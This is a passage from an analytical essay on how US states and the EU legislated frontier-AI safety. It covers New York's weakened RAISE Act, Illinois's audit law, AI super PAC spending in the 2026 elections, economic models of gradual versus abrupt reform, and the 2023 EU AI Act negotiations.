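Hochul's official reason was vagueness. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." This was a fair criticism of the ban, because a developer preparing a launch could not have known what a court would consider an unreasonable risk. Courts apply similar standards in negligence cases, but there they have generations of precedents to work with. Hochul could have fixed the problem by defining the tests a developer had to pass, and vagueness does not explain why the fines fell by nine-tenths.

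Industry pressure may also explain Hochul's changes to the bill. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backed, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. In December, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an ad against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress and later lost. One source who had seen the changes guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

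Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected government decisions. Her campaign had also recently received $250,000 from the other side, through a fundraiser held by Bores. Lapowsky's sources said her draft went further than New York's own technology lobby had asked, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. If Hochul had simply been following local lobbyists, she would have kept that language. She may have wanted to match California because President Trump was about to sign an order against a patchwork of state laws, and identical laws would be harder to describe that way.

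OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law after she signed it, while calling for federal legislation. By then it added little to what California already required of them.

If the sponsors refused the governor's draft, she could veto the bill, and they would have to start again in January. A veto would have lost them less than it seemed, because California's law already bound the same large companies. By agreeing, they gained the faster reporting, the new office and a second attorney general with power to enforce the rules. But the law starts in January 2027, more than nine months later than the version the legislature passed would have.

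### Why Illinois kept the audit

Illinois passed SB 315 with only five votes against, all from Republican senators, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill in the legislature. TechNet objected to the bill's audits, warning that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Pritzker said Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were captive to interests that profited from the lack of regulation.

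The split in the industry made it harder for TechNet to persuade legislators that audits were unworkable, because two of the best-known companies that would be audited supported the bill. It doesn't explain why those companies accepted in Illinois what the industry had resisted elsewhere.

The most likely reason is that the audit had become easier to pass. An early version of New York's bill required the auditor to check compliance with a whole section, including the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. An auditor might have had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with duties such as following its own safety framework. When sponsors gave up the ban, they made the audit more like an inspection of a company's paperwork than a judgment about its model.

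Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, called the law a huge step forward but pointed out that a company could do everything it had promised, satisfy its auditor and still release a dangerous model. He wanted outside experts to judge whether models were ready for release.

The delay also made the audit requirement easier for companies to accept. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the law takes effect in two waves, with the framework and audit duties in the second, about 18 months after Pritzker signed it. That gives companies time to find auditors, and to persuade Congress to override the requirement before they pay for the first audit.

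OpenAI had another reason to cooperate. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois committee in April that similar laws in Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction without Congress. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer that already had to comply with California's law could benefit if a third state adopted most of the same text, even if that state also required an audit.

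The politics of safety had also shifted. At the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos from the public. California and New York had made their decisions before then. Nobody can tell from one state how much each cause contributed. But a drafter elsewhere could copy the narrower audit and the later start, and couldn't count on an event like the withholding of Mythos.

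Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed audit rules covering auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, update them monthly and summarise their concerns for directors every quarter. An engineer might report a broken promise that an auditor could miss by reading only what managers provide.

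### California turns to the auditors

Illinois created demand for auditors before there were agreed qualifications for the job. In September 2026, California addressed the supply of auditors with AB 1405 and SB 813. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their misconduct. This partly answers the objection that auditing lacks standards, because a state that registers auditors can also remove them from the register.

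SB 813 began as a version of the voluntary private certification that Ball favours. As a buy-off, it offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A developer would accept outside checks if they cost less than the legal risk they removed. This is the same inequality as before, with the chance of losing a lawsuit in place of the chance of a strict law. But if certification were easy to get, the public would give up some of its right to compensation in return for very little.

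Neither draft followed Illinois in requiring every large frontier developer to hire an auditor, so companies had less to fear from either one. A register of auditors could still make a later mandate harder to resist, because opponents could no longer argue that the state had no way to identify competent ones.

### What else changed between 2024 and 2025

A lot happened in the year between the decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53, so we can't be sure that Wiener's concessions explain the bills' different fates.

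Developers had taken on similar duties elsewhere. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and many did so in the following months. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the European Union's code, which also requires a framework. Once a company has written a framework for the EU, a second version for California costs much less, so C would have fallen even if Wiener had conceded nothing.

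The federal alternative to state regulation had weakened too. In 2024, opponents could argue that the federal government was already acting under President Biden's order, but they lost that argument when Trump revoked it. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so companies could no longer expect Congress to block those laws soon. Both events made state regulation more likely and meant that companies could expect to lose more by resisting it.

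In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Their announcements of these safeguards also gave governors better reasons to sign a safety law than they had a year earlier.

New York's bill helps test these explanations. The legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, under the same national conditions, and Hochul still refused the ban and the larger fines. The changed conditions were therefore not enough to win a governor's approval for the strongest provisions. Hochul and Newsom are different people with different voters, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the content of SB 53 mattered as well as its timing.

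### A base to build on, or the wrong things to give away

Supporters of the compromises see them as a first step. Bores said the New York law proved that SB 53 was not the ceiling on AI safety "as some in industry were trying to claim." The sequence of laws partly supports him. New York started from California's text and shortened the reporting deadline, then Illinois started from both and added the audit. Each sponsor could point to an existing law that had not driven developers away and ask for one more duty.

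His Senate colleague Andrew Gounardes tried the same thing in New York. On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the rewrite, he introduced a bill to bring back yearly outside audits. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would let developers choose their own auditors until 2029, then require them to use auditors accredited by the office that the compromise had created. Without that office, he would have had to propose a new agency along with the audits, as SB 1047 originally did.

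Critics can reply that only the less demanding provisions have returned. None of the three state laws lets officials block the release of a model they consider too dangerous, and none requires a developer to be able to shut one down. Illinois brought back the audit, but it tests a company against its own promises, so a developer can make it easier to pass by weakening its framework. Opponents of a stricter law can also cite a light one as an argument against it. Lapowsky notes that some people had already suggested SB 53 as a national standard, and one of her sources complained that a law meant as a floor would suddenly become the ceiling.

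The record so far supports Bores on reporting and audits, where later laws added to earlier ones within a year. It supports the critics on the power to block a release, which California's governor rejected in 2024, New York's removed in 2025 and Illinois did not adopt in 2026. A sponsor who expects to seek stronger rules later should therefore be more willing to concede dates, fines and paperwork than the legal basis for stopping a release. A later legislature can raise a fine by changing one number, but restoring that legal basis would reopen the argument about who decides when a model is safe.

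New York's ban was the strongest provision in any frontier bill that an American legislature passed in 2025. The sponsors could have kept it only if Hochul would have signed the bill after they refused her terms. If she would have vetoed it, they lost nothing by giving up the ban.

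## Decide when to fight in public: campaigns and the 2026 elections

The sponsors of New York's bill settled on the governor's terms because she could veto it and they had little means of making a veto hurt her politically. In a public fight, a sponsor or campaign group tries to create that political risk by making an issue so prominent that politicians fear voters more than donors, then asks them to pass the law over the companies' objections. Companies can use elections too, and in 2026 two networks backed by AI money each spent tens of millions of dollars, often on opposite sides.

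### How each side uses publicity

A public campaign can help even a sponsor who expects to compromise. In the earlier example, a company had no reason to accept a $15 million compromise while the bill that would cost it $100 million had only a 10 percent chance of passing. If a campaign raises that chance to 30 percent, resisting costs the company $30 million on average, so it has a reason to accept the compromise.

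A campaign can also backfire. Suppose 50 Democrats and 8 Republicans support a bill in a US Senate with 56 Democrats. The bill is two votes short of the 60 needed to end debate, so its supporters run ads calling opponents tools of the AI industry. The other six Democrats decide to support the bill, but five of the Republicans take offence and withdraw their support. The bill then fails with 59 votes.

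Companies have an easier task because they usually need only to stop bills. They can spend heavily to defeat one sponsor and deter other legislators. Spending $8 million against each of 50 possible sponsors would cost $400 million, but spending it against only one would deter the other 49 if they believed they could be next.

Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, set the pattern in 2024. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Fairshake spent $200 million in 2024, divided between the parties, and that a major bill the industry wanted later became law. Brown,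 a Democrat in a strongly Republican state, might have lost anyway, but the threat worked as long as other politicians blamed Fairshake for his defeat.

These groups often avoid mentioning their industries. During the Illinois primaries of March 2026, AI and crypto committees mostly promised voters that their candidates would fight President Trump and support liberal policies, as Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*. Politicians still get the warning, but voters hear little about regulation. Companies would want this because, as Culpepper found, business loses power as voters pay more attention. The threat also has to be credible, and it became less so in Illinois, where Fairshake spent over $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate.

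### Who paid for the two AI networks

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to push for a single national framework with light rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Investors who own shares in many start-ups have an interest in avoiding fifty sets of state rules. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections, and the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* treats that distinction sceptically.

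Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, although its co-leader Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, told CNBC he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not use it to influence a candidate's election. The condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use the $40 million for public education and save its other money for campaigns. Carson has said the organisation raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's first gift, but it doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check.

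Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It already publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring its rivals to do the same would cost it little and would stop them from saving money by doing less. But the law would bind Anthropic too, and Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to block releases, which could delay his own products.

After the election, NDTV Profit published a tally of both networks' results.

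| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known funders | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic (for public education only), Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million, in NDTV Profit's tally | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures are hard to compare with other counts. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined $117 million. A tracker of congressional races would leave out state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

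### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, ran for the Manhattan seat in the US House that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future began opposing him in the Democratic primary in November 2025 and eventually spent more than $8 million. It attacked him for working at the data company Palantir in the past, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among its donors.

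The group accepted the RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it, but kept campaigning against Bores. CNBC attributes this largely to his push for the stronger version. Since the dispute over the bill had ended, the continued campaign makes more sense as a warning to future sponsors than as lobbying on that bill.

Bores presented himself as the candidate AI billionaires wanted to stop, and the attack on him brought him support. Transformer counts more than $19 million in backing for him from groups that favour AI safety rules, including over $13 million from Public First's Democratic arm and $3.3 million from a committee funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. Employees of AI companies gave another $450,000 directly to his campaign.

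His opponents then used this help against him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Leading the Future said much the same. Bores answered that the contest was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't.

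On 23 June, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, by about 39 percent to 35 percent. Lasher had the support of Nadler, Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who spent at least $10 million to help him. Bloomberg and Leading the Future together spent about $18 million, close to what the pro-safety groups spent on Bores, so neither side had a large advantage in outside money.

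The result made little difference to how the district's next representative would vote on AI, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Carson, whose network was spending millions on Bores, had said "We win either way" before the vote.

Some of Bores's supporters think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent in November to 31 percent the day before the election. But Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, so Bores seems to have gained mainly at the expense of weaker candidates. Bores also had $19 million of spending in his favor by then, and nobody can separate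 its effect from that of the free publicity from the attack.

It is even harder to tell whether the campaign frightened other politicians. New York's Andrew Gounardes introduced his bill to restore audits while the ads against Bores were running, and Illinois's governor signed an audit requirement 13 days after Bores lost. This suggests that the campaign didn't deter some politicians. But legislators who were deterred would have quietly dropped their bills, so we can't count them.

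### Donors leave, and South Carolina surprises them

The victory over Bores drew money to Leading the Future's opponents. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

OpenAI's employees also objected. The Brockmans had promised $50 million, but by the end of September they had decided not to give the remaining $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace the decision to pressure from staff. *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that Brockman called the super PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI. AI developers employ too few people to swing many elections, but those people are hard to replace,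 and their objections held back $25 million. In mid-October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again either.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Sherrod Brown, whose defeat had made Fairshake's reputation, won a Senate seat in Ohio the same night after campaigning against data centres.

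Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the US House. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won with the network's help. Their victories make it harder to argue that sponsoring an AI law ends a political career, though they don't show that voters chose either man because of his law.

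### Why 41 wins out of 48 says little

A committee can get an impressive record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Suppose it supports 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25 percent chance. Even if its money changes nothing, about 41 of the 48 should win.

Leading the Future made similar choices, backing many candidates who held safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records published in the Intercept five days before the vote, found that AI super PACs put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on the fight over Bores.

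Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, although its latest report showed $34 million in the bank. Less than a third of the $7.4 million had gone to competitive races, and none would have without Graham's. Public First had spent just $1.1 million. Campaign-finance observers told the Intercept that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future said instead that money goes further in primaries, where few voters know the candidates. Both explanations are plausible, but the second doesn't explain why Brockman and Conway left.

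Spending on safe seats can still buy access. A member of Congress who won by 30 points will take a donor's call, and a company that wants to block a federal law needs only 41 senators. But the company can't be sure that the politicians it funds will support its positions. Leading the Future backed Byron Donalds, the Republican, for governor of Florida, but he endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House races, called for federal guardrails.

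The national swing to the Democrats makes both networks' records harder to interpret. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had backed them. Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, so its results partly reflect how many of each it backed. Graham's loss in such a Republican state was striking, but Democrats also won in Texas that night, and data centres were only one of her problems.

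### Voters who oppose data centres may not want frontier rules

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23 percent of voters in the same poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Voters also approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

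These figures probably exaggerate how many votes the issue changed. People who care about an issue can call it a major factor even when they would have voted the same way without it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centres.

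Opposing a data centre is also different from supporting an AI safety law. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 Americans about data centres and let them explain their opposition in their own words. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. A safety law such as California's SB 53 does not address electricity bills, and a developer could answer most of these complaints by using less water and paying for its own power lines, without changing how it tests a model.

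A sponsor of a frontier bill can still benefit from public anger at AI companies. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. But politicians can get credit for standing up to AI companies by restricting data centres, which voters can see, without regulating frontier models. Unless the sponsor connects the anger to frontier models, perhaps by pointing to the cyberattacks of 2026, it will lead to zoning laws instead of frontier regulation.

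### One letter was enough in Utah

Opponents stopped a Utah bill without an election campaign. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, resembled California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same deadline for incident reports. It also let whistleblowers sue and required plans to protect children who use popular chatbots.

A Utah House committee approved Fiefia's AI bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A president cannot veto state laws, but Utah's Republican leaders had good reason to avoid a quarrel with him. By calling the bill unfixable, the White House also left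 Fiefia no changes to offer in exchange for its support.

Fiefia ran for the state senate that spring and criticised AI super PACs while campaigning. On 23 June, the day Bores lost, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Local issues may explain much of that margin, but he had defied a Republican White House over AI and still won easily among Republican voters. So his colleagues had probably overestimated how much voters would punish them for supporting his bill.

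### Working with companies or against them

Advocates of regulation disagree about how far to cooperate with AI companies. Public First is one of the more cooperative groups, since its network takes Anthropic's money and supports candidates from both parties. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026, campaigns openly against the industry. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) lists union members, AI safety researchers, progressives, and current and former OpenAI employees among the group's backers. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana whom Leading the Future supported, and both lost.

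The best argument for cooperating with AI companies is that passing a law takes more allies than a campaign against them is likely to win. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." He has an interest in discouraging confrontation, but he is right about the votes. Supporters of regulation need some Republicans, and a campaign that treats AI safety as a Democratic cause could lose them. Safety rules that only one party supports are also vulnerable when the other takes power, as when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Companies that support a bill can also weaken objections from the rest of the industry, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Illinois when they supported a bill that TechNet called unworkable.

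Advocates of confrontation reply that a law written to win companies' consent will require little beyond what they already do. A group that depends on a company's money may also choose its opponents to suit that company. In Illinois, according to Brown, both AI networks opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation. Company support can also put voters off. Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of three Midwestern states in which about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance has a stake in that result, but Bores's opponents evidently also thought that accusing him of such backing would hurt him.

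Much of this disagreement depends on which clause an advocate wants. For published safety plans and audits, cooperation has produced laws in three states, and a public fight would risk losing allies for little gain. There is more reason to fight for the power to block a release, because governors in California and New York refused it and many developers would lose far more from it. But Amodei supports such a power, so advocates could have one large developer on their side, and attacking the whole industry might lose its support.

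Advocates could have one group threaten companies while another negotiates with them, but this only works if someone can call off the threat. A senator who is negotiating with a developer can't promise that Guardrails Alliance will stop its ads, so the developer may see no point in settling. Leading the Future created the same problem for its own side when it accepted the weakened RAISE Act but kept attacking Bores. The next bill sponsor to get an industry offer has less reason to believe that a concession will stop the industry's attacks.

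## Choose between gradual and abrupt change

A sponsor has to decide how much to ask for at once, whether she bargains with companies or fights them. She could propose licences for frontier models now, or start with reporting and add stricter duties later. Economists studied this kind of choice around 1990, when developing countries were opening to trade and Eastern Europe was replacing central planning with markets. Their models explain why voters resist changes that would help most of them, and when small steps can get around that resistance. The EU AI Act is a partial test, because the EU passed its duties in a single law but staggered their start dates.

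### Why a majority can reject a reform that would help it

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) give an example in *Resistance to Reform*, restated here with 100 voters. Forty work in an industry that a trade reform would help, and each would gain 0.2 units of income. The other 60 work in an industry it would hurt. Of these, 20 would switch industries and also gain 0.2 each, while 40 would lose 0.2 each. The reform would raise total income by 4 units and help 60 voters, so it would pass if everyone knew in advance how they would fare.

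But nobody in the shrinking industry knows who the lucky 20 will be. Each worker there has a one-in-three chance of gaining, so each expects to lose:

1/3 × 0.2 − 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ −0.067

All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails. They are rational and not unusually afraid of risk, and they may know that most voters would gain. The result does not depend on a well-organised lobby.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that hurts most of them. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 70 voters lose a little and 30 gain more, but 90 of the 100 cannot tell which group they will be in. Those 90 each expect a small gain of 0.015, so the reform passes. The losers then learn that they have lost and can vote to repeal it. When voters reject a reform, they don't find out who would have gained, so they keep rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this uncertainty favours the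 status quo. Repeal isn't certain, though, because people who have retrained or invested under the new rules have a reason to keep them.

Their historical cases are Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments there opened their economies against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. The cases fit the model but offer little guidance to a legislator who needs votes before anyone has seen the benefits.

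A start-up that cannot tell whether an AI law will cover it is in a similar position to the 60 workers. Under California's $500 million revenue test, almost every start-up could see that it would avoid the main duties. But with a precise limit, the few covered companies also know that they are covered, and they have the money to fight, so the limit probably reduces the number of opponents more than it reduces their budget.

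### Why small steps meet less resistance

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models Eastern Europe's transition, assuming that people are unsure how well the reforms will work and how they themselves will fare. It finds that gradual reforms may be easier to start, because a voter who can call off a reform after its first step risks less than one who has to accept the whole package.

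Dewatripont and Roland recommend starting with reforms that create support for later ones. They also find that gradual reform may bring more investment, because investors gain less by waiting to see what happens. For example, a firm might hesitate to train AI auditors if it expected the next legislature to repeal a sweeping audit law, but train them once a modest requirement had survived an election.

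A single large change saves time and avoids a period in which parts of the old and new systems work badly together, as when a factory can set its own prices but still has to buy materials from a state monopoly. It may also be harder to undo, though Roland's *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* describes both approaches as ways to make reform irreversible. Fast reformers try to limit what the next government can do, while gradual reformers try to build support at each stage. In an earlier version of Dewatripont and Roland's model, gradual reform can also become hard to reverse if it attracts enough investment.

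Making a change quickly prevents its reversal only if the change is hard to undo. A government that has sold thousands of factories cannot easily get them back, whereas President Trump needed only a signature to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. The government's sudden action against Anthropic in June 2026 lasted 18 days, and a legislature can repeal a licence requirement. In AI, companies make most of the irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights.

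Economists still disagree about whether gradual or rapid reform worked better in Eastern Europe. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that early, rapid reformers had shorter recessions and did better on income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index. But Poland and Estonia could move fast partly because their voters broadly agreed on leaving the Soviet system, which may also have helped the reforms succeed. *On the speed of economic reform*, a simulation published by the Bank of Finland, finds that even a fairly small chance of reversal makes gradual reform the better choice. New reforms reduce growth at first and raise it later, so a country that abandons them early has slower growth without the later gains. American AI policy has already changed direction with a change of president, so an American sponsor should take the risk of reversal seriously.

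Gradual reform can also go wrong because people anticipate its later stages. In van Wijnbergen (1991), *Should Price Reform Proceed Gradually or in a "Big Bang"?*, sellers who expect the government to free prices in stages hoard goods until prices rise. The resulting shortages make the reform look like a failure before it has had time to work. An AI developer that expected licensing in two years could similarly rush to release its models before then, especially if the law exempted those already on sale. A drafter could discourage this by removing that exemption.

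### How climate policies built their own supporters

Many economists consider a carbon price the cheapest way to cut emissions. But California and the European Union supported clean technologies first and priced carbon later, according to *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017). The early measures lowered the cost of clean energy and created businesses that profited from it. Those businesses then had a reason to support stricter climate policy, which would help them grow. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls this a "green spiral", a term coined by the political scientist Nina Kelsey.

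Kelsey also worked on *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), which identifies four barriers to strict climate policy: high costs, opposition from established interests, weak public institutions, and other jurisdictions that do less. The paper argues that an early policy helps if it weakens one of these barriers without making the others worse. The team published the argument in a journal as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018).

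A series of increasingly strict laws is not necessarily a successful sequence, so Pahle and colleagues ask for evidence that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy weakened it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that these causal links are hard to establish.

The American state laws meet part of this test. An auditor cannot check a developer's safety promises until the developer has made some, and California required such promises before Illinois ordered audits of them. But many developers had already made them voluntarily before California's law, and the politics of AI safety changed between the two laws. California's law may have made the Illinois audit requirement easier to design without being the reason it passed.

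AI laws also differ from clean-energy policies in who profits from them. A subsidy for solar panels creates companies that will lobby for more solar power, but nobody earns much from a duty to publish a safety framework. An audit requirement is closer to the climate case because auditors profit from it and could press other states to adopt it. Their lobbying would do harm if it favoured expensive paperwork over useful tests. Meckling and colleagues warn of a similar problem in climate policy, where early measures can give favoured businesses excessive profits or commit a country to a poor technology.

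### An example: report first or license now?

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that frontier models pose a high risk. She values a licensing law at +10 if the risk is high, because it would prevent serious harm, and at −8 if the risk is low, because it would delay useful products for nothing. Passing no law is worth 0. Licensing now is worth

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8

so she votes against it.

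Now suppose she could first require reporting, which costs 1 and reveals whether the risk is high. She would then support licensing only if the reports showed that it was needed, and would avoid the loss of 8 if it was not:

0.4 × 10 − 1 = +3

A legislator who opposes licensing today could therefore support reporting even though it might lead to licensing. A company confident in its models' safety might also accept reporting, because it would expect the results to weaken the case for licensing.

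The calculation changes if the evidence arrives late. By then, developers may have released the dangerous models, or thieves may have copied them. If the delay destroys 80 percent of the benefit, licensing is worth only 2 when the risk is high:

0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2

Reporting first is now worse than doing nothing. The two options are equal when delay destroys 75 percent of the benefit. If the benefit halves every year, she has two years to collect the reports and pass the second law. If it halves every six months, she has one year, and the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to publish its proposed reporting rule in 2024. Gradual change stops working when gathering evidence and acting on it takes longer than the stricter rule would remain useful.

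The table shows how other assumptions affect the choice.

| Assumption | License now | Report first |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.8 | +3 |
| Delay destroys 80 percent of the benefit | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Reports are right only 80 percent of the time | −0.8 | +1.24 |
| Licensing is worth +15 if risk is high, and delay destroys 80 percent of that | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Unreliable reports leave less room for delay. If they are right only four times in five, the legislator will sometimes miss a real danger and sometimes license safe models. Reporting first is then worthwhile only if delay destroys less than about 39 percent of the benefit. In the last row of the table, the possible harm is larger and the chance to prevent it is disappearing, so she does better to license at once, even though she still thinks the risk is probably low.

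In the original example, starting with reporting also loses its value if the legislature has less than a 25 percent chance of passing licensing after the reports show a high risk. (This ignores other uses of the reports, such as helping hospitals prepare for cyberattacks.) The legislator could put both steps in one law, with licensing to begin automatically if the reports showed certain results. That would save time and avoid a second vote, but companies would recognise it as a licensing bill and might fight it as hard as if licensing began immediately.

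### The European fight of late 2023

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI and set no specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to make developers test such models and reduce their risks. The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member governments. By October, negotiators were discussing a compromise that would put heavier duties only on the most powerful models.

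In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to this approach and proposed in a joint paper "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risks came from how people used AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than the underlying models. France and Germany each had a young developer that hoped to compete with American companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral lobbied against binding rules for models, and its advisers included Cédric O, the former French digital minister.

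The three governments needed only one more government to block the whole Act. They represented about 47 percent of the EU's population, enough to keep the Act's supporters below the required 65 percent, but a blocking minority must also include at least four governments.

Their argument had some merit, because fixed compliance costs would be a bigger burden for Mistral than for Google or Microsoft. But if the law regulated only uses, a small business that built a product on someone else's model would be responsible for flaws it could not see or fix. The developer could test the model once on behalf of thousands of customers.

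Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The deal would require every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training content, with some exemptions for open models. CSIS puts the threshold for these basic duties at 10^23 training operations. Heavier duties, including testing and incident reporting, would begin at 10^25 operations.

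The three governments did not get self-regulation without penalties, but they got a threshold far above the computing used for Mistral's published models at the time, and the Act left most details to a later code. CSIS reports that member governments had been reluctant to regulate frontier developers from the start. Even the Parliament's strongest supporters of regulation never seriously considered requiring developers to be able to shut down their models or imposing duties on cloud firms, both of which California's SB 1047 soon proposed.

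In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the campaign to protect a European champion had also benefited a large American company. Mistral's worries about cost may still have been sincere, since a start-up needs money and customers. But the partnership suggests that a government should check who might come to own a national champion before weakening a law for its sake.

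### The Code of Practice moves the dispute to 2025

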